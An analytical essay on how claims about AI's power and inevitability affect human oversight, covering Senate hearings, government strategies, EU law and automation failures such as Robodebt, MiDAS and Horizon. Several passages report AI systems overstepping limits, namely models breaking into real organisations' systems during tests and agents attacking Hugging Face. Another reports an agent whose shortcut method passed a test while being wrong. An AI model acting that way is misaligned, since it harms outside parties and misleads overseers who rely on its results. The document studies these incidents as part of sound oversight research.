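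Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He suggested that the model might have picked up information about it in training. But he thought it more plausible that the search had involved more existing knowledge and human direction than claims of autonomous discovery implied. Independent discovery is also possible, and is common in science. Amodei said that a Stanford team had described a similar but distinct system.

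Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, supported part of Mestre's second explanation. He noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author had worked in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel prize for CRISPR. Such experts can influence a search by choosing the enzyme, the database and the reports to follow up, even if they never tell an agent what to find. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw a real change, because Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

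The announcement left other people with three things to verify. The easiest is the repeating pattern, which any biologist with the right DNA sequences can look for. Finding out what the system does will take much longer. Bonnie Berger of MIT pointed out that scientists find interesting patterns fairly often and that the bottleneck is establishing their function, TecnoAndroid reports. With CRISPR, that took about twenty years. The third thing to verify is how much of the discovery was Claude's own, which outsiders can't determine without Anthropic's records.

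In an ordinary dispute over who was first, two groups can compare dated notebooks and drafts. Mestre's drafts can show what he knew and when, but they can't show what Claude had learned before it began its search.

Anthropic could help by letting independent scientists read the prompts and the agents' full logs, and search the training data for Mestre's work. It could also rerun the agents' search with a model whose training ended before he uploaded his drafts, without giving the agents access to them. If that model found the same system, the drafts couldn't explain the discovery, although earlier publications and the scientists' instructions still might.

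## How the stories appear in hearings, policy documents and company rules

Amodei cited the enzyme system to the UN Security Council, whose member governments decide how much oversight AI companies face. Heads of AI companies have been making similar claims to the US Senate since 2023. The Senate's published transcripts record what senators heard, which claims they repeated and what rules they asked for. The transcripts are weaker evidence of why a law passed or failed, because legislators also respond to donors, party leaders and voters, and seldom discuss these influences at a hearing.

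### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach chose early hearings because, as the political theorist Langdon Winner argued, people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it first appears, before money and habit fix its course.

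Leach listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, then worked through about 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared. She found three:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building it in line with American values, and the country must stay ahead of its rivals (she calls this AI nationalism).

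She says that industry witnesses often put these ideas forward and that senators took them up.

Leach writes in her account of the method that 21 people testified, but later that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. The correct total is 21, because her appendix names three witnesses at each of the first three hearings and four at each of the last three. If ten of them represented industry, industry made up slightly less than half of the witnesses rather than a clear majority.

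Ten is also a generous count, because the appendix lists only eight of the 21 as industry alone. The other two are Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, professors whom Leach classes as both academia and industry. Bengio is an odd person to count among people who present AI as inevitable, since he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Three more witnesses at the last hearing had past or present industry ties, and including them would bring the total to 13. Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is too strong on any of these counts.

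### Curing cancer, one day

Leach thinks senators often dropped the uncertainty in industry testimony and talked as if the claims were already proven. In May 2023, Altman told the senators that OpenAI was building tools that could "one day" help with problems like climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this. In July, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, left out that qualification when he gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses."

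If senators regularly talk about hoped-for cures as if they already existed, it could weaken oversight. A year's delay for safety tests seems much harder to justify when patients are waiting for an existing cure than when the cure is only a hope.

The evidence that senators regularly drop qualifications is thin. According to the official record of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened that session by speaking of AI's "potential for benefits in curing diseases". He kept the qualification in his prepared remarks and dropped it later in conversation. Leach's other main example is Senator Dick Durbin, but he used "potential" twice in one sentence and said that drug companies "could" use the technology. People often drop qualifications when they talk. To show that senators did so more often than the witnesses they were echoing, someone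 would have to count the hedged and unhedged claims of both groups, and Leach reports no counts.

The largest claim about benefits came from Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimated that artificial general intelligence would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the US stock market, and notes that Russell didn't explain his evidence at the hearing. But Russell did include the condition "if we succeed".

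### The genie and the gold rush

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world. Leach sets this beside a remark by Senator Cory Booker that there was no way to put the genie back. Booker made his remark at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), and Dally didn't testify until 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*), so Booker can't have taken the image from Dally's testimony. Both men were probably using a stock phrase about technology.

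Blumenthal's rejection of a pause is a more serious example. At the July hearing he mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush in the Wild West. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to think that no legislation would slow or "meaningfully shape" AI.

She is right about the pause. Earlier in the afternoon, Blumenthal had called AI "an inexorable flow of development", and he gave the rush for gold, rather than any defect in the idea, as his reason for dismissing a pause. But he complained that the gold rush had too few law enforcers. In the same hearing he called for a regulatory agency, licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, and tests and audits by independent bodies. He also wanted legal limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare.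 He hadn't given up on shaping development, since an agency that can refuse a licence can stop a project.

The claim that AI is inevitable therefore led Blumenthal to rule out one option, but it seems to have made the others more urgent to him. This fits the earlier point that somebody must still decide who may use a technology nobody can stop, rather than the simpler theory that people who think AI is unstoppable stop asking for rules.

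The other speakers that afternoon also combined large claims about AI with demands for more control.

| Speaker in July 2023 | What he said about AI | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Development is inexorable, and AI could escape control | An agency, licences and independent audits |
| Russell | AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion | An agency, and forced recall of systems that break the rules |
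| Bengio | A rogue AI could appear within a few years or a couple of decades | Regulation, liability, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable |
| Amodei | AI could help many more people misuse biology within two or three years | Compulsory tests and audits, in place by about 2025 or 2026 |
| Senator Josh Hawley | A few AI companies could become "governments unto themselves" | A right for Americans to sue AI companies |

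Russell made the largest claim about benefits and proposed one of the toughest rules. Under his plan, a company whose system broke a rule would have to withdraw the system until the company could show that this would never happen again, even if the company went out of business. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, all three witnesses nodded.

One hearing can't show how often this combination occurs. Blumenthal said that all three witnesses' written testimony had reinforced his constituents' fears, so the panel was not a random sample of opinion. Industry witnesses at other hearings wanted less regulation. In May, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself.

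Witnesses at the sixth hearing challenged the idea that it was too late to act. In a transcript from Tech Policy Press, a senator thanks two of them for the assurance that "the horse was not out of the barn". He then says he fears Congress will do too little too late, as it did with social media, and calls the companies' race a gold rush again.

Congress had still not created Blumenthal's agency by the autumn of 2026, but its earlier failure to regulate social media is evidence against blaming stories about AI. Hawley complained in July 2023 that senators talked a lot about the big technology companies but that there was "absolutely zero movement" towards putting meaningful legislation to a vote. In the years he was describing, those companies mostly sold advertising, and nobody expected social media to become more intelligent than people. The same obstacles could have stopped Congress from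 regulating AI.

### An American way

AI nationalism is the hardest of Leach's three understandings to connect with any one policy. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Dally wanted any rules to preserve the US lead. Both treated national pride or rivalry as a reason for light regulation.

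Senator Amy Klobuchar used similar language for the opposite purpose. In the Senate Judiciary Committee record, she says Congress should "put in guardrails and have an American way of putting things in place". She worried that the United States would defer to other countries' rules because it had none of its own. Leach quotes only the words from "American way" onward, then moves directly to Gupta's argument for leaving the market alone.

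Hawley's nationalism led him to propose another kind of restriction, limiting or banning components made in China. He also objected to AI companies' use of low-paid workers in Kenya. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, told the senators that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from China and that its developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. His assessment is now old, but it shows that the senators heard an expert question the race with China while they were discussing it.

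Leach did all the coding herself, looking for industry power and guided by theories about how powerful groups shape what others think they want. A second coder with a different theory might have coded Klobuchar's remark as a demand for regulation. Leach also had no comparison group, such as hearings on medicines or aircraft, where companies presumably also promise great benefits but still face strict rules. She did not measure effects on bills or votes.

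Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), an older study that she cites, comes closer to tracing such an effect. He found that executives at more than fifteen hearings of another Senate committee had defined privacy as users' control over their data, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often adopted the industry's practices in its guidance. An official document that adopts an industry idea is better evidence of influence than a senator's use of the same metaphor, although the officials may have agreed with the idea for their own reasons.

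### One story, four governments

Governments also tell these stories themselves. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 official documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, including strategies, a presidential speech and an executive order. They found nearly the same argument in all four countries:

1. AI is a revolution, and it is coming whatever we do.
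2. Other countries are racing for it, so a country that hesitates will lose wealth and security.
3. Nobody knows whether the results will be good or bad.
4. The nation therefore needs its leaders to take charge.

The German government warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense wrote that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and reduce Americans' standard of living.

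Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the first and last steps contradict each other. If nobody can change the course of AI, leaders have nothing to decide. They think the contradiction is politically useful, because the revolution makes the subject important and the uncertainty gives politicians a reason to step in.

The four governments then based very different plans on the same argument. Germany concentrated on manufacturing and promised to protect citizens' self-determination. President Macron warned that technology could become an instrument of control and called for a moral responsibility to prevent this. The first Trump administration promised to remove barriers to innovation. The Chinese government wanted AI to give early warning of threats to public order and to track changes in people's psychology, so oversight in its plan mostly meant using machines to monitor people.

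The same story can precede very different plans, so it doesn't determine by itself how strictly a government will control AI. The similarity is also unsurprising given that Bareis and Katzenbach chose documents that governments had labelled as AI strategies, and a government that thinks AI is overrated has little reason to write one. We therefore can't learn from these documents whether governments that reject the story oversee AI differently.

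Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the strategies can make it hard for a country to change course. A minister who has promised great things from AI, and paid laboratories and companies to deliver them, can't back out without looking foolish. This could affect oversight even if the minister stops believing the story, since an audit that found serious failures would embarrass the department that paid for the system. But they did not trace the spending to see whether this happened, and they note that governments revise or abandon their strategies, especially when a new party takes power. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe one such reversal. In January 2025, little more than a year after President Biden's order on making AI safe, President Trump issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

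### When rival stories compete

The European Union received many incompatible stories when it asked for comments on the draft of its AI Act, which it passed in 2024. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law*. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of his findings, respondents disagreed about what AI is, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with lawmakers about which features of AI should matter for regulation.

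Lawmakers who receive 302 submissions are less likely to mistake one industry's view for common sense than senators who hear three or four witnesses at a time. But a submission shows what an organisation wanted the lawmakers to think, which may not be what its staff believe. Disagreement among the submissions also doesn't show which ones changed the text.

Even a strict law may leave some of the industry's assumptions in place. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that the EU has taken over Silicon Valley's habit of treating technology as the answer to social problems. They see a structural tension in the EU's choice to combine the binding AI Act with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies must still comply with the Act, whatever its drafters thought about technology.

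Oldenburg and Papyshev describe how a story can narrow the options people consider. Besides the texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andreessen, they read the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does now. The three groups agree on very little, but each says the future is headed in one direction unless people adopt its own remedy:

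- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to build a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence.
- Andreessen wants markets free of regulation.
- DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to help design it, with the right to refuse it altogether.

Oldenburg and Papyshev think this pushes out more ordinary measures, especially those that apply after something has gone wrong. They say that procedures for complaints and redress are underdeveloped, and that victims get compensation for only a small number of AI incidents, usually under other laws such as intellectual property law. At the insurer described earlier, a duty to compensate customers could do more to keep human review going than any of the three manifestos.

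However, a government's policy can be broader than any one manifesto, because a minister who reads all three will find more options. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks as well as bias and misuse, and they praise its range.

Oldenburg and Papyshev are less convincing when they find the same fatalism in laws. Biden's 2023 executive order applied extra duties to systems trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, and they object that this assumes more computing power means more danger. But a regulator could choose such a threshold without believing any story about the future, because computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested the system. They concede that it's unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

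Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more confident that stories of catastrophe have already changed policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech. A year later the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice. Their strongest example is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction warning, helped to draft. It would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable.

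The bill shows that people who tell a frightening story can get demanding rules written into legislation. But the governor vetoed it in 2024, so it doesn't show that the story was enough to make those rules law. Bareis and colleagues also argue that the alliance between Elon Musk and President Trump, and Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance, brought the extinction agenda to the centre of US policy. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's 2025 order, which treated regulation as an obstacle. This is Andreessen's view and nearly the opposite of what people worried about extinction usually ask for.

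### Decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards its models need. It had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

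This is the inevitability argument with competition added. It is less likely that Anthropic had come to think its systems needed less checking. Amodei was already warning senators about extremely dangerous AI in 2023, so the belief that AI is dangerous can't explain why the company changed its rules in 2026. Competition could explain the change, and so could the wish to keep earning money. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, because both give the company a reason to continue.

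In September, President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, writing that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). His position fits neither of the two stories. Someone who thought machines had made human judgement unnecessary would not rely on one man's intelligence. Trump was choosing his own discretion over rules, which a politician can do whatever he believes about AI.

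On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, but on the same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In 2023 Blumenthal had called similar promises to the Biden White House "unspecific and unenforceable".

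Amodei had asked for more than this on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. His reason was partly a story about very powerful machines. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it.

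The essay is consistent with the February decision, because a company that won't stop alone can still want limits that bind everyone. But other things besides the belief in self-improving AI were pushing Anthropic towards more oversight, and any of them could have produced the same essay. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, and by September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Federal regulators were investigating the industry. Limits on the pace of progress would also suit companies that are already ahead.

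OpenAI's decisions that summer are easier to explain, because they came soon after particular failures. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company later shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Altman's talk of a genie that July did not prevent either decision, though the company might have acted sooner under a more cautious chief executive.

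In November, after the September promises, Representative Ansari was still asking Congress to legislate. The AI Kill Switch Act would be legally binding, unlike the White House accord.

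## Cases in which organisations removed or discounted human review

An existing law on how to calculate welfare payments did not protect Australians when their government automated the collection of welfare debts in a way that broke it. According to Information Age, a royal commission later considered 1,092 submissions and heard 115 witnesses. It could examine internal memos and legal advice, so its findings are much better evidence of why people reduced oversight than speeches at a hearing.

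For each case below, we need to know what the decision-makers heard about the system, what they believed, why they said they were reducing human judgement, and what else could explain their decision. The best-documented cases come from Australia, Michigan and Britain, and none of them involved modern AI. They test the influence of the belief that machines are reliable, which is older and more modest than the belief that they are all-powerful.

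### Robodebt

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records to find large discrepancies. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. In 2015 the government adopted a plan, later nicknamed Robodebt, to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the aim was to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement in the department.

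If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software divided her earnings evenly across the period her employer had reported, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what she had earned in each fortnight. Suppose she worked for 10 fortnights at A$1,300, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 16. The software would average her earnings to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$3,200 in total, although she owed nothing. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

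Robodebt's software could not depart from its fixed rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that debts based on incorrect data "were issued with no review". By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of the people the online system had handled. The department could have predicted this, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in its 2015 trials.

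Robodebt got through Cabinet on a false statement about law and procedure, not a story about all-powerful machines. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a memo told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that it needed none and that the way of assessing income would not change. This gave Cabinet no reason to ask who would catch the mistakes.

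People were calling the Robodebt scheme a technological triumph within six months of its launch, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The government had already approved the scheme by then, so this praise can't have caused the decision, but it may have made it harder to reverse.

The recorded reason for removing people was to save money. Officials left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion over eight years, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

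False beliefs about welfare recipients may have mattered more than any belief about computers. The commission found that there was very little fraud, but that the ministers responsible had given the opposite impression for years. Officials also assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. But compliance officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year, and had probably found most of the money owed.

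Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who can only correct it afterwards. Robodebt removed most of the compliance officers, who could have stopped incorrect debt notices from being sent. Trust in the software might help explain their removal, but it can't explain how the government treated the people who tried to correct the scheme afterwards.

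When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave him a false explanation of it. His report accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Even officials who thought the software was accurate would have had no good reason to hide legal advice.

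The department had automated the reviews largely to avoid paying for staff. But the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, to deal with enquiries rather than to improve accuracy.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

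The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for it. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027. Payments to people who asked for an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using income averaging.

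Legal reform has been slower still. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The government responded that a framework could be transparent while "harnessing the speed, cost and efficiency benefits" of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. It described a government system in which a reviewer who finds a problem can only order a new assessment, and the system then makes the decision again.

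### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which let it find people guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing their cases. The system sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. It also treated people as fraudulent if they didn't answer a questionnaire within ten days, although many no longer used the online account it was sent to. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

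The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
| The computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 10,000 |

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often, but 44 in every hundred were still false accusations, which is a terrible rate. The comparison also can't show how many errors the staff prevented, because they may have dealt with different kinds of case.

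The state had promised savings and better detection of fraud. Less is on record than in the Australian case about what its managers privately expected, but their incentives are clear. The agency cut about 400 jobs around the time MiDAS started, and the penalties went into a fund it could spend. Most of the harm from the system's errors fell on the people it accused, as it fell on customers in the insurer's case described earlier. A manager who knew the software's limits could therefore have made the same choice.

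Michigan passed a law in 2016 that forbids its unemployment insurance agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. The state refunded about $21 million to people it had wrongly accused, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to sue for damages.

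### Horizon and the presumption of reliability

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall it showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes in cases linked to Horizon.

English courts helped the prosecutors by presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament abolished this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data entry. After that, an accused subpostmaster had to produce evidence of a fault, although the Post Office and Fujitsu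 held the records that might reveal one.

Even a very reliable computer can be poor evidence of a crime. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in every thousand. If there are also 120 real thefts a year, investigators will see 240 shortfalls a year, half of them caused by the software. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but a subpostmaster with a shortfall is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The presumption can lead a court to consider how often the software is right overall, when it needs to know how likely a shortfall is to be real.

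Some early investigators may have sincerely trusted Horizon, but trust is a weaker explanation for the Post Office's later conduct. After a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office still defended Horizon until the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. Admitting this sooner would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions, so the Post Office had a strong reason to keep calling the system reliable, whatever its managers believed.

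The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found that some people at the Post Office, including senior staff, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. An Act of May 2024 had quashed most of the remaining convictions, and by mid-2025 the government had paid victims more than £1 billion. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but the presumption was still in force that July.

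A legal presumption can remain in force after people stop believing it. A judge who thinks computers often make mistakes must still apply a presumption that they work correctly until the law changes.

### Contracts, calls and chatbots

In June 2025, ProPublica reported that a software engineer working for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had used a language model to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The program classified more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. It processed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It estimated that about 1,100 of them were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

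The engineer told ProPublica that mistakes were always made and that he would never recommend simply doing what his code said. He was working to a 30-day deadline set by a presidential order, for a government that wanted to cut spending. The deadline and the desire for cuts explain why someone would use an unreliable program better than faith in AI does.

The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but this doesn't show that the program caused the cancellations. To find out, an auditor would need the reviewers' notes, including how long they spent on each contract and how often they disagreed with the program.

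In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an automated voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant.

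The story that humans are no longer needed seems to have changed a decision here, though the wish to save money could have led to the same cuts. The bank could correct its mistake within weeks because unanswered calls are easy to count and the staff had a union. A manager who removes the people who look for errors has no similarly visible sign that the cut was a mistake.

### Supervising agents in a laboratory

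Official records rarely describe a reviewer's daily work in detail. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards. Because their job was to find failures, they probably checked the agents' work much more closely than people who use agents for their normal work.

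In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. It produced a tidy file, and its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass the test. The team discovered the error only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

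Suppose turning on the light increases the speeds of four flies by 1, 3, 5 and 11 units. The average increase is 5, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer. If the next group's speeds increase by 1, 3, 9 and 11, the average is 6, but the same shortcut gives 9. A reviewer who checks only the first answer would approve a method that fails on the next group.

In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher first looked at a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But the graph can look plausible even when the labels are wrong. For example, one common programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame without causing an error message.

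Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it, and enough time to intervene. They argue that companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to judge when to press it. Commercial pressure partly explains this, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a useful account of an agent's work.

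A complete log isn't a useful account either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, and many people could find the answer themselves in that time.

The laboratory team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. An agent given sparse instructions had to guess the method, but writing detailed ones meant doing much of the scientific thinking for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. A scientist who has to write out every step to trust the result may save little by delegating the work.

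The fieldwork did not test whether people who expected more from AI checked it less. But Passi and Singh draw attention to a different reassuring story, that humans are in control. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Such a story can reassure people without exaggerating what the AI can do. Laux cites evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. A company or government could therefore reduce demand for outside checks by announcing that it has a human reviewer, even if the reviewer has no realistic chance of finding the errors.

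### What officials expect when they buy

When a public body buys a system, the contract often determines how much review is possible, because it sets whether staff can inspect the system's rules and records. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how the cities acquire AI. They found that purchasing rules that long predate AI influenced which systems the cities bought and who had power over those systems. The cities acquired some tools without the usual scrutiny because the tools were free or cheap.

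An official can avoid a formal review by buying a tool that costs less than the review threshold, even if she doesn't think the tool is infallible. The interviews were about purchasing, so they don't show whether officials with higher expectations arranged for less checking. As with the insurer's manager, a researcher would have to ask officials before they decide what error rate they expect, because few people will admit after a scandal that they expected the system to work perfectly.

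### The cases nobody investigates

The cases above are a biased sample because governments hold inquiries into disasters. Suppose 1,000 organisations automate a decision. Sellers praise nearly every product, so managers at 900 of these organisations hear that the system is excellent.

| What managers heard | Scandal | No scandal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is excellent | 18 | 882 | 900 |
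| Nothing of the kind | 2 | 98 | 100 |

Two percent of organisations had a scandal, with or without glowing claims beforehand, so the claims made no difference. Someone who studied only the 20 scandals might blame the claims, because they came before 90% of them. To see that the rates were equal, she would also have to study the organisations where nothing went wrong.

Some of those organisations were right to reduce human involvement. Australia had computerised much of its welfare administration long before Robodebt, which made it considerably more efficient and gave some protection against bad decisions. In aviation, as Laux notes, manufacturers have limited manual flying for safety, and some aircraft can override a pilot's input. Such successes are easy to overlook because public inquiries usually investigate failures.

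The bias can also hide harm. Robodebt became a scandal quickly because thousands of people received demands for money and could tell journalists that the figures were wrong. But someone whose application a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. If strong belief in a system leads an organisation to stop looking for errors, its failures are among the least likely to come to light, so a study of known scandals would underestimate the effect of that belief.

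Inquiries also tend to look for misconduct, because the public wants to know who is responsible. Investigators can find a hidden legal opinion, but there is no record of an official who never thought to ask how often the software was wrong. In the records of Robodebt and Horizon, money and self-protection explain more than faith in machines does, but part of that difference may come from what people write down.
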